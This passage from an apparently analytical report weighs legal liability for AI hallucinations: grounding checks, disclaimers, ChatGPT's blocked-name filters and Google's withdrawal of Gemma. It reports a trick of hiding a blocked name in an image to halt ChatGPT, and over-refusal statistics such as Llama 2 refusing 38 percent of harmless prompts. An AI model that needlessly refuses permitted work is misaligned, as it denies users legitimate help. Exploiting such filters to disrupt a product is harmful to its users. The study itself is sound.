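|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | The user reads and combines the pages | Poor or irrelevant pages | Very low under Section 230 | Only after notice of an obvious violation |
| Quoted extracts | Quick for simple questions, weak when the answer is spread over several pages | Missing context, wrong person, errors in the source | Low unless the presentation changes the meaning, with more copyright risk | Untested, but the Munich court's objection to invented claims would not apply |
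| Rewritten summary | One answer drawn from many pages | The same errors, plus invented and merged claims | Unsettled | The firm's own statements, under the Munich ruling |

The case for summaries in ordinary search is weaker than their popularity suggests. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent without making users more satisfied. Fewer clicks also mean that fewer people open the pages that would expose an error. Summaries are more useful when a question requires comparing ten documents, which few users would read themselves.

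For a question about a private person's criminal record, quoting the source is a better design than summarizing it. There is little information to combine, and a quotation is likely to keep details that a summary tends to drop, such as a first name, a town or a date, which can show the reader that the source is about someone else.

Developers can also make a model quote more as it writes. *CoCoLex* (2025) describes a method for legal text that leads the model to copy from retrieved documents, so its answers stay closer to them.

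### What checking costs

Checking by hand is not feasible at this scale. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two graduate students took about ten hours to check some 120 claims from ten answers. The study's automatic checker agreed with the students on whether a source supported a claim 87.9 percent of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. The checker's web searches cost 11 cents for all ten answers, plus the cost of running a small model. A search company would not need those searches, because it already has the pages its summary came from.

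Suppose a check costs one cent per answer and prevents four-fifths of the harm from unsupported claims. Under the Hand formula, the check is worth running if those claims cause more than 1.25 cents of expected harm per answer, or $12,500 per million answers. A single loss of $24.7 million, the amount Wolf River Electric alleges, would justify checking about two billion answers.

Checking an AI system's claims can remove correct ones along with the errors. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave AI systems a set of papers and asked whether a research question was still open. The systems made 38 claims that a paper came close to answering the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of them. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 errors but also threw out 3 of the 12 correct claims. This cut the share of wrong claims from 68 to 36 percent.

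Results are similar for legal text. *GANDR* (2026) compared an automatic audit of legal answers with the judgments of two legally trained reviewers. The audit caught 87.5 percent of the claims the reviewers questioned, and they agreed with 80.2 percent of its warnings. It did poorly on negative statements, such as a claim that no court has ruled on a point, because there may be no page to cite.

Comparing an answer with its sources can't catch an error that the sources share. If an article about another man gives only the surname MacIsaac, a checker that looks for the surname and the crime will approve a summary that names the wrong MacIsaac. Claims taken from false or manipulative web pages also pass the check. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector labeled as AI-generated about 16 percent of 19,154 pages cited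 by search assistants. Such detectors make mistakes, but the result suggests that an AI system can cite claims that another system made up.

The check also creates evidence. If a checker flags an accusation and the firm publishes it anyway, a claimant who obtains the log can argue that the firm knew of the problem. Henderson and colleagues note that when liability depends on knowledge, developers may prefer not to investigate what their models say or why. This incentive to stay ignorant is strongest in suits by public figures, who must prove actual malice. Ignorance helps the firm much less in a negligence case, because the claimant can compare the summary with the sources it links to and argue that the firm should have done the same.

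### Whether courts reward checking or links

Most courts that have considered grounding have given providers credit for having a retrieval system without asking how well the sources support the answer. In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim by a man named Liang over wrong information a chatbot gave him about a university campus. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that liability required fault and found none, partly because the provider had used the accuracy measures common in the industry. The court held that reviewing the accuracy of everything a general chatbot writes was not technically feasible. The law firm Gowling WLG lists retrieval-augmented generation among the safeguards that have helped Chinese providers win such cases.

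The Munich court expected Google to check its overview against the linked pages. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because checking whether a known page supports a sentence is much easier than finding out whether every sentence is true. Checking claims against known pages is feasible in 2026, since three university researchers did it for 98,020 claims.

American courts have not yet given a developer credit for such a check. Disputes under Section 230 are about where the words came from, so checking helps only indirectly, by removing the invented claims that are least likely to be immune. A judge in a negligence case could be more demanding, especially if the claimant's expert showed that a cheap check would have caught the error. In Starbuck's case, invented sources may count as evidence of malice, which gives Google a reason to make sure that its links are real. That alone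 does not give it a reason to make sure that the linked pages support the text.

For now, the law mainly rewards retrieval and real links. The main exception, the Munich ruling, is not final. Google's record fits this pattern. When it moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy rose, but the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support also rose, from 37 to 56 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The model change alone may explain this. But a wrong answer can embarrass Google, while few users will notice a correct answer with an irrelevant link.

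## Disclaimers and warnings

A developer has to pay for every check of an answer against its sources, but it can write one disclaimer that covers every answer the system gives. With a disclaimer, the developer doesn't have to improve the model or reduce the number of questions the system answers.

A disclaimer is also the easiest precaution to prove in court, since the developer needs little more than a screenshot and its terms of use. AEI quotes OpenAI's terms, which tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". Every user gets the same wording, so a developer can use the same exhibit in many cases, although the Starbuck ruling suggests that it may also need evidence of who saw the disclaimer.

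### Whether a warning changes what a statement means

The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks such notices protect AI companies very little. In *Large Libel Models*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, he first argues that users who accept the terms may give up their own right to sue over wrong information, but not the rights of someone else whom the answer defames. MacIsaac agreed to no terms when other people searched for his name.

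Volokh then argues that an accusation can still be defamatory when it comes with a warning that it may be wrong. For example, a newspaper that says its research shows John Smith is a child molester can't escape liability by adding that this might be inaccurate. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a person who repeats a libel can be liable even if he says he doesn't believe it, so a general admission that errors happen can hardly be a defense. The law makes narrow exceptions, such as for telling a friend about a rumor that her employee is a thief. Volokh argues that nobody would need these exceptions if saying "this may be wrong" were enough to avoid liability.

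He accepts that a notice describing the text as fiction may work, because fiction asserts no facts. But a company that wants people to use its chatbot for research can't tell them that the chatbot writes fiction. The Munich judges saw the same tension between warning readers not to rely on an AI Overview and claiming that it is useful.

The opposing view is that clear warnings stop a reasonable reader from taking the output as fact, and without a factual assertion there is no defamation. Judge Cason accepted this in Walters. Volokh's fellow blogger Orin Kerr suggested that nobody who had tried ChatGPT could think its output was accurate. AEI adds a policy argument that journalists have a reason to verify what they publish, because the victim of an unchecked ChatGPT accusation would have a better case against the newspaper that printed it than against OpenAI. That argument works when somebody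 publishes the claim, but it does less for MacIsaac, who lost a concert because people read a summary and believed it.

In reply, Volokh's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, cites OpenAI's warning, in its GPT-4 technical report, that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. OpenAI also promoted GPT-4's results on bar exams and other tests. Kerr's remark may have been fair about early chatbots, but it becomes less convincing as chatbots become more accurate.

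Volokh has the better argument about general notices. A footer that appears under both a correct recipe and an invented conviction doesn't help the reader tell them apart. *Walters* is a weaker precedent for footers than it looks, because ChatGPT had also given Riehl a warning about the specific answer, telling him it couldn't open the document it went on to summarize. The rumor comparison is imperfect, since a person who repeats a rumor chooses to repeat it and no one at OpenAI chose the words about Walters. But that difference affects whether OpenAI was at fault, not whether the words accused Walters of embezzlement.

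Businesses that put a chatbot on their own website have had little success with similar defenses. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

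### Warning or redesign

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) says that when a safer design is reasonable, the maker should generally adopt it rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. People may never see a warning, may not read it, or may be careless.

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic put a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tire exploded. Its label warned against doing this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, because the jury had evidence that a safer design was available for the edge of the tire that grips the rim.

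In the worked example, grounding costs $115,000 more than a disclaimer and prevents $220,000 more harm, so a court that applied the rule would expect the firm to ground its answers even if it put a disclaimer in the footer.

This rule is harder to apply to text. Product liability may not cover a chatbot's answer at all, and it suits physical injury, such as a patient taking the wrong dose, much better than damage to a fiddler's reputation. The main difficulty is that a different tire edge can remove most of one specific danger, whereas no known design prevents all false statements by a language model.

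The rule is therefore most useful for specific faults with a known fix, such as summarizing a document the system never opened or citing a page for an accusation it doesn't contain. For errors that remain after reasonable redesign, a warning is appropriate, and product law may require one. In a defamation case, a court could reach a similar result through negligence, using the alternative design test that New York University's clinic proposed in Walters.

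### What warnings do to readers

The legal argument partly depends on how readers behave, which Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They showed 419 people 18 answers each, written by GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were true, a third contained a subtle falsehood and a third a blatant one. About half the participants saw a notice on every answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The notice raised the share of subtle falsehoods that people rated inaccurate from 25 to 32 percent, and of blatant ones from 48 to 57 percent. It did not make them more suspicious of true answers.

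The warning cut missed falsehoods by 9 percent for subtle errors and 17 percent for blatant ones, compared with the 5 percent reduction in harm that the worked example assumed for a disclaimer. People still missed about two-thirds of the subtle errors. The warning had no significant effect on whether people chose to share an answer, which matters more to someone whose reputation is at stake.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The team made sure that much of the advice was bad. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

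On the logic questions, the reminder helped people tell good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong and differed from their own answer, 44 percent switched to it, compared with 56 percent without the reminder. When it was right, 71 percent switched, compared with 66 percent. The combined improvement was significant, but final scores did not differ significantly. On the bean jars, the reminder did not significantly improve people's use of the advice. Participants could not look anything up, so the reminder could only make them think again. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a notice that never changes.

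Other results are less encouraging. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) used a randomized trial with medical students to test the notice that ChatGPT shows its users. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not change how far the students followed the diagnostic advice. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tried to lower people's trust in AI before they read a misleading article. People became more skeptical of AI in general, but the article's specific false claims influenced them about as much as before.

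In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 made-up medical conversations, seven of which included a disclaimer. For those seven, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50 percent for advice about a rash, which most thought accurate, to 89 percent for a dismissive answer about heartburn, which most thought wrong. The advice seems to have mattered more than the disclaimer, but the evidence is weak because everyone saw the conversations in the same order and the wording of the disclaimers varied.

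Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. Links to sources worked better because they make checking easier. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also worked better, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

People's own accounts of what they do are more encouraging. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking its output, three-quarters said they did so at least sometimes. Some said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but that habit won't catch a plausible falsehood about a stranger. Even people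 with strong reasons to check often don't. According to Blanchard and colleagues, one public database had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by mid-May 2026.

Specific warnings cost more to produce than a standard footer. A developer has to test its system subject by subject to tell users where it fails, and it needs the same reliable confidence estimate that abstention requires to flag an individual answer as doubtful. If courts give a standard footer as much credit as a specific warning, the developer has no legal reason to pay for the specific one.

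### Fewer medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), the best-known measurement of disclaimers in AI answers, found that they have become less common. This contradicts the expectation that developers will add more disclaimers as their legal exposure grows, since disclaimers are inexpensive and useful in court. The researchers asked every model 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines, 100 in each of five areas, and repeated each question three times. They then searched the answers for explicit statements that the AI was not a medical professional or could not replace one.

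Models released in 2022 included a disclaimer in 26.3 percent of answers, compared with 12.4 percent for 2023 models, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. In tests on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

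The trend is less regular than these averages suggest. The team ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years are the models' release years. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2 percent of its answers, so most of the others must have been close to zero already. The paper also gives a 2025 average of 1.05 percent for images, which does not match its own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type, and the four 2025 models average about 10 percent.

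Two design choices matter more. Sharma and colleagues used the models through developer interfaces, not the consumer apps, so they could not have seen a notice at the bottom of the ChatGPT screen. They also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) did count how often models advise seeing a medical professional. It gave four models 227 descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms that patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent advised consulting a professional, and the advice was more urgent in more urgent cases. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer in the earlier study, plainly told patients to see a professional in 89 percent of its answers. The two studies used different kinds of questions, and a person with unexplained symptoms needs a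 doctor more often than one asking about a drug interaction. GPT-4o also did most of the rating. Still, the two studies are compatible, because models may have stopped saying that they aren't doctors while still telling people to see one.

Smaller studies have mixed results. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5, on low back pain. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* covers X-rays of children's hips.

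| Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 common patient questions, 2025 models | Statement that the AI is not a professional or cannot replace one | 0.97% |
| 227 descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms | Advice to consult a professional | 97% |
| Low back pain, text questions | Health disclaimer | 82.8% |
| Low back pain, questions with images | Health disclaimer | 28% |
| Children's hip X-rays | Statement that the AI cannot give medical advice or a diagnosis | 60.0% (Claude) to 96.9% (GPT-4o) |

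The hip study is the hardest to reconcile with Sharma's because it used a similar definition but found disclaimers in nearly all of GPT-4o's answers, while Sharma's found almost none in the model's late 2024 versions. The decline is well supported for one kind of sentence, in one set of questions, through one means of access, but not for AI warnings in general.

### Why the disclaimers declined

Greater accuracy alone doesn't explain why developers would remove disclaimers, though it is the explanation most flattering to them. A more accurate model causes less harm, so its developer has less to fear, but a disclaimer with no drawbacks would be worth keeping even if the risk were small. The correlation between accuracy and fewer disclaimers is also hard to interpret, because newer models tend to have both, whatever the reason.

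Disclaimers also don't reliably appear where errors are most dangerous. Across all years, Sharma's team found them in 14.1 percent of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 2.5 percent of answers about drug safety and interactions. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no relationship between how often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case were harmful and how often they carried a disclaimer. The results for images fit the theory better, since models warned more often about images that suggested serious disease.

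Competition for users gives companies a good reason to drop warnings that irritate people and do little for their safety. Respondents in Kelley's survey disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred to be told to double-check the results. Kelley and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings. The survey came after most of the decline in warnings, so it shows that this motive was plausible, but not that companies acted on it.

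A company can drop the disclaimer from its model's answers without losing much legal protection if it keeps a notice in the terms of service and at the foot of the screen. Judge Cason credited such notices in Walters v. OpenAI, and her ruling doesn't require a new warning in each answer. A fixed notice is also easier to prove than a sentence the model may or may not generate. Economists should therefore predict that liability leads companies to put a disclaimer somewhere, and a study of answers taken from developer interfaces can't test that.

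Weak legal pressure probably made it easier for developers to leave out warnings. With no known award of damages against a developer for a false answer, developers had little reason to add warnings if that meant losing even a few users. Differences between companies support this view. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, sell to the same American public under much the same law, yet Google's models included far more disclaimers with medical images than the others did. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that warnings came and went in clusters of dates, which suggests that they depended on software changes rather than the seriousness of the complaint.

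Competition, fixed notices and weak legal pressure together fit the evidence better than any one of them alone, though the evidence can't separate their effects. Sharma and colleagues suggest giving identical prompts to the apps and the developer interfaces, which would show whether the warnings moved or disappeared.

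## Refusing whole subjects, blocking names and withdrawing products

Refusing all questions about a person or subject prevents false answers, which a disclaimer does not, but it also blocks every true answer. Developers rarely announce such refusals, and the best-known example was discovered by accident.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that typing the name David Mayer ended their conversation with ChatGPT. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the error occurred wherever the name appeared in a request, and even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) reported that ChatGPT deleted a half-written answer and showed an error message. Users soon found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley,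 Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the halts to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule outside the language model that stops any output containing a listed name. The names caused no errors in the interface that other businesses use to build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had therefore blocked the names in its own app without changing the model, which could still falsely accuse these people of crimes in another company's product.

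Fear of defamation claims explains well why ChatGPT blocked Hood's name. ChatGPT had described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal. He told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that OpenAI first ignored his lawyers' letter and then replied aggressively, relying on a small disclaimer on its website. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's answers about him only after he had also gone to the press. Hood says he dropped the case, but *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reports that his lawyer called the outcome a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the false content. Either way, the block was in place by mid-2023, a few months after he threatened to sue, when Ars Technica ran into the error on his name.

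Turley, an American law professor, had a similar grievance. ChatGPT had described a sexual harassment claim against him over a student trip to Alaska that never took place, and had cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He never sued, and he says OpenAI never contacted him. Turley (2024) wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that OpenAI had corrected the problem by "erasing the individuals in question".

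Privacy law offers a different explanation. EU data protection rules let people ask a company to erase or correct personal data about them. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using this right against ChatGPT, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI answered his request by blocking his name. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes an earlier case, from 2023, in which the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data because ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. Hanff reported that OpenAI put a filter on his name. He then demanded that OpenAI delete the models themselves, apparently without success.

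| Name | Known dispute over false statements | Known privacy request | What tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue in 2023 | None | Blocked in December 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley | Objected publicly, did not sue | None | Blocked in December 2024 and April 2025 |
| Guido Scorza | None | Wrote about having his data deleted | Blocked in December 2024 |
| Jonathan Zittrain | None | Says he made none | Blocked in December 2024 |
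| David Faber | None | None | Blocked in December 2024 |
| David Mayer | None | None; OpenAI called the block a mistake | Unblocked by early December 2024 |
| Mark Walters | Sued in 2023 | None | Not blocked in December 2024 |

OpenAI has not said that it blocked anyone's name to avoid a defamation claim. A spokesman told The New York Times for *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) that ChatGPT may withhold information about people "to protect their privacy", and that the company does not comment on individual cases. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake. Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, defended the conclusion that OpenAI blocked names to avoid defamation claims in a comment on the Techdirt article, partly because OpenAI reads his articles and has not disputed them. That is weak evidence, because a company facing possible lawsuits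 has good reasons to stay silent.

Liability and privacy probably each explain some of the blocks. Neither explains the block on Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies internet governance. If fear of lawsuits were the only reason for blocking names, we would also expect a block on Walters, the only person in the table who sued. Reforming defamation law could remove the reason for Hood's block, but it would not affect requests like Scorza's, because European privacy law gives people rights over inaccurate data whether or not they could win damages.

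At least one block remained long after the publicity. MRC Free Speech America (2025), an American conservative advocacy group, still got the error when it asked about Turley in April 2025. It is unclear whether the remaining blocks are still in place. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* now describes a formal procedure for people to ask the company to keep particular information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. The company weighs each request against free expression and the public interest.

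### Why blocking is attractive after a complaint

A company can delete an inaccurate entry from an ordinary database and confirm that it is gone. Binns and Edwards explain why a developer cannot confirm that a language model will never repeat a false claim. Users can phrase a question in endless ways, small changes in wording can produce quite different answers, and the model picks each next word partly at random. A developer can train the model until the false claim stops appearing in tests, but cannot test every question.

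James Keene's suit against Google illustrates the problem, if his allegations are true. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatized his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarizes his complaint, which dates the first false AI Overviews to May 2025. One described Keene as serving life without parole, and another described him as having murdered three women. In June 2026, about nine months after the case reached federal court, an overview allegedly still placed him in a North Carolina prison for life. He alleges that such claims continued, in varying wording, into late September.

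A name filter stops all these variants at once, as long as the answer contains the name. Programmers can add one in a day, whereas retraining takes much longer. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that privacy regulators commonly expect a company to act within about a month, and suggests that this might be impossible for a language model. A developer can also easily prove that a filter works by typing the name in front of a judge and showing the error message, while a claim that the model has become more accurate would need expert evidence.

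Blocking a name also reduces damages. Hood said OpenAI's changes limited the harm to his reputation and therefore the compensation he could expect, which made an expensive trial harder to justify. The Starbuck ruling and the fines in the Munich order give developers further reasons to block a name once somebody has complained.

A softer version would list the names in the developer's hidden instructions to the model and tell it to say nothing about those people, or nothing defamatory. Binns and Edwards think this would help somewhat but is unlikely to be foolproof. It depends on the model following the instruction, while a filter works whatever the model writes.

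Name filters also fail when an answer identifies someone without naming them, as a response to a question about "the mayor who exposed the banknote bribery" could do with Hood. Nor does blocking a name necessarily end a dispute. Fortune reported that Robby Starbuck's 2025 complaint against Meta accused the company of letting its AI spread falsehoods about him for months and then "fixing" the problem by wiping his name from its written responses. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologized that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

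### What a block costs

Blocking a name first harms other people who share it. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter may have been meant for a theater historian in Manchester who died in 2023, although nobody has confirmed this. His family told The New York Times that in his last years his travel plans were blocked and his payments frozen because a Chechen rebel had once used his name as an alias. If the filter was meant for either man, it also failed to distinguish between people with the same name.

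A developer has little reason to count these costs. Suppose 500 people share a name, answers about each are worth $5 a year to users, and the developer keeps 30 percent of that value. One of the 500 has complained, and more false answers about him would do $1,000 of harm, which the developer would have to pay for. Blocking the name costs the developer $750 in revenue and saves it $1,000 in damages, so it does. Society gives up $2,500 worth of answers to prevent $1,000 of harm. If only one person had the name, the same block would cost society $5 and would clearly be worth it.

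Outsiders can also use a name filter to interrupt the product. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid the name David Mayer in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to the text.

Users also lose true information. If a chatbot stops at Hood's name, users won't read a false claim that he took part, but they also won't learn that he was the whistleblower, which is what he most wanted people to know.

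Turley objects to this as a complainant. He never asked OpenAI to remove him, and he suggests that people may need a "right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten. He concedes that American law recognizes no such right, and it is hard to see how it could, since a company generally has no duty to write about anyone. His stronger complaint is the practical one that OpenAI owes him nothing for leaving him out, so its executives have no financial reason to replace the block with a correction.

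OpenAI's removal procedure is more precise than a filter because it can cover one piece of information instead of a whole person. The company says it considers the person's role in public life and the accuracy, age and sensitivity of the information. It also says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts, and that an authoritative source such as a court decision helps. This suits someone whose conviction a court has overturned. It is less useful to someone whose crime a chatbot invented, because there would be no court decision to cite.

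### Withdrawing a model or a subject

Google went further with Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. In autumn 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, found that Gemma answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" with an invented story and links to fake news articles. She published a letter to Google's chief executive on 31 October. Within hours, Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*).

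Google did not mention Senator Marsha Blackburn when it explained why it had removed Gemma. It told Fortune (2025) that it had built the model for developers and researchers and never meant it to answer factual questions. Analytics Insight's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Marsha Blackburn Defamation Storm* quotes a notice saying the removal was meant "to prevent this confusion", and adds that developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface.

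The timing points to politics and publicity as the immediate cause. A senator had just questioned a Google representative about Gemma at a hearing and presented the answer as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Liability was in the background, because Starbuck's suit, filed that same month, names Gemma among the products that defamed him, according to yam News. But a lawsuit alone rarely prompts a response within hours. Keene alleges that false statements about him continued for more than a year. How fast a company withdraws a product may depend more on who complains than on how much the company could owe.

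Withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio didn't satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), published by her office, reports that Google called the statements unavoidable hallucinations and considered the removal sufficient. She replied that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and that developers had built it into hundreds of other products, which Google could not recall. She is right about this, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer impose a name filter or a subject ban on the copies and has to rely on how it trained the model before release.

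Blackburn also said that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. A claimant could use a comparison like this in court to argue that Google had a safer design available. But one question is weak evidence, and Gemini is a larger system that can search the web. Blackburn's proposed remedy, shutting the models down until Google can control them, would amount to refusing every user on every subject.

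Two other products were withdrawn in 2023 for stated reasons other than tort liability. Binns and Edwards mention that Italy's data protection authority briefly banned ChatGPT, partly because it gave out inaccurate personal data. Stanford University took its Alpaca model offline over hallucinations and running costs.

Subject limits can be less drastic than they sound. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its products for tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. Many people on social media concluded that ChatGPT would stop discussing medicine and law. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied that the rule was not new and that the model's behavior had not changed. The clause restricts what customers may do, so it protects OpenAI much as a disclaimer would. Liability is the most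 likely motive for such wording, but ChatGPT still answered users' questions on both subjects.

In January 2026 Google stopped showing AI Overviews for certain searches about the normal range of liver test results, after the Guardian reported that the summaries were misleading. Google declined to comment on individual removals. Slightly reworded searches still brought up summaries, which suggests that Google had blocked only the searches in the news, not the whole subject. Publicity is the best explanation for the removals, since no patient is known to have brought a claim. Unlike in Turley's case, the ordinary links remained on the page, so users lost only the summary.

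### How often models refuse needlessly

The usual tests of needless refusal consist of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a stuck computer program. On XSTest, a set of 250 such questions from 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent outright with its standard instructions. Developers have since treated such refusals as a defect. Anthropic said in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45 percent fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor.

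This fall in refusals of questions that merely sound dangerous is the opposite of what a simple theory of over-deterrence would predict. Liability for false answers has been weak, while customers notice refusals at once and can switch to a competitor. On hard factual questions, however, some newer models abstain more often than older ones did, which is often an improvement.

These scores are also almost useless for detecting blocked names. Five or six names would not move the average on a test of several hundred questions, and researchers often run their tests through developer interfaces, where Ars Technica found that the filter did not operate. To detect such blocks, somebody would have to ask the consumer app about many named people, including people who have complained and comparable people who have not. 404 Media and Ars Technica did this on a very small scale. The New York Times cites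 Turley's and Zittrain's work in its copyright suit against OpenAI, so 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited there and got no errors. That ruled out the theory that the filter covered every writer cited in the suit, but it could not show how many names were blocked.

### Breathing space for errors

American courts protect some false statements so that people don't stay silent for fear of making a mistake, and they call this protection "breathing space". In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) argue that defamation law should extend it to AI hallucinations, which they consider inevitable and sometimes even desirable. They say defamation law already accepts certain human failings as inevitable errors because punishing every slip would be bad communications policy.

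Under this proposal, the law would treat a developer as a distributor of information if it warned users how common hallucinations are and how much risk they carry, and kept search records for a limited time so that a claimant could prove that a falsehood had harmed his reputation. In American law, distributors such as bookshops are generally liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the material was defamatory. The law would treat users who negligently passed on a falsehood like careless journalists.

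In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh accepts much of the worry about the total cost of liability. He expects weaker claims to follow once the strongest succeed, and companies must pay lawyers even when they win. Juries may also wrongly decide that a safer design was available. OpenAI could afford lawyers, insurance and the occasional verdict, but a new competitor might not. He expects companies to respond by limiting what their systems write, at least about real people, which would also keep some accurate information from users.

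But Volokh says other industries have raised the same objections to liability for defective designs, and the law has generally let the claims go ahead. Car makers, for example, get no immunity for their driverless cars. The reasoning is that the people a new product injures should not have to pay for innovation, and that the threat of liability pushes companies to find designs that are both useful and safe.

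Volokh then gives the best counterargument. Crashes kill people, so the law might keep negligence liability for injury and property damage but drop it for harm to reputation. A reporter can take extra care over a story about a private person, and can write about a senator knowing that ordinary negligence won't lead to liability. An AI system may be unable to tell private people from politicians, so a developer that feared negligence claims might soften the system's answers about both. Volokh calls the choice hard. He also quotes Justice Byron White's remark that businesses outside publishing have to pay for the damage they do as a cost of doing business.

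Volokh's general argument is better for people like Ashley MacIsaac than Lidsky and Daves's proposal. Under their proposal, Google could have escaped liability for the first false summary by warning its users, even though general warnings change readers' behavior very little. MacIsaac might then have been able to sue only the First Nation that canceled his concert.

The proposal to hold developers liable as distributors would reduce one kind of refusal. A developer that owes nothing for an error it hasn't heard about has no legal reason to keep its system from discussing people in general. But the proposal would not have kept Hood's and Turley's names from being blocked, because both had complained, and distributor liability begins when the developer learns of the falsehood. A name filter is still the fastest and safest response at that point.

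Volokh's list of the strongest claims suggests a narrower rule. He puts fabricated quotations first, along with quotations that a company's system keeps repeating after somebody has reported them as fake. Software can check whether a quotation or a web address exists, so for those errors, at least, a developer could meet its legal duty without blocking the person's name.

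## How online platforms and doctors responded to liability

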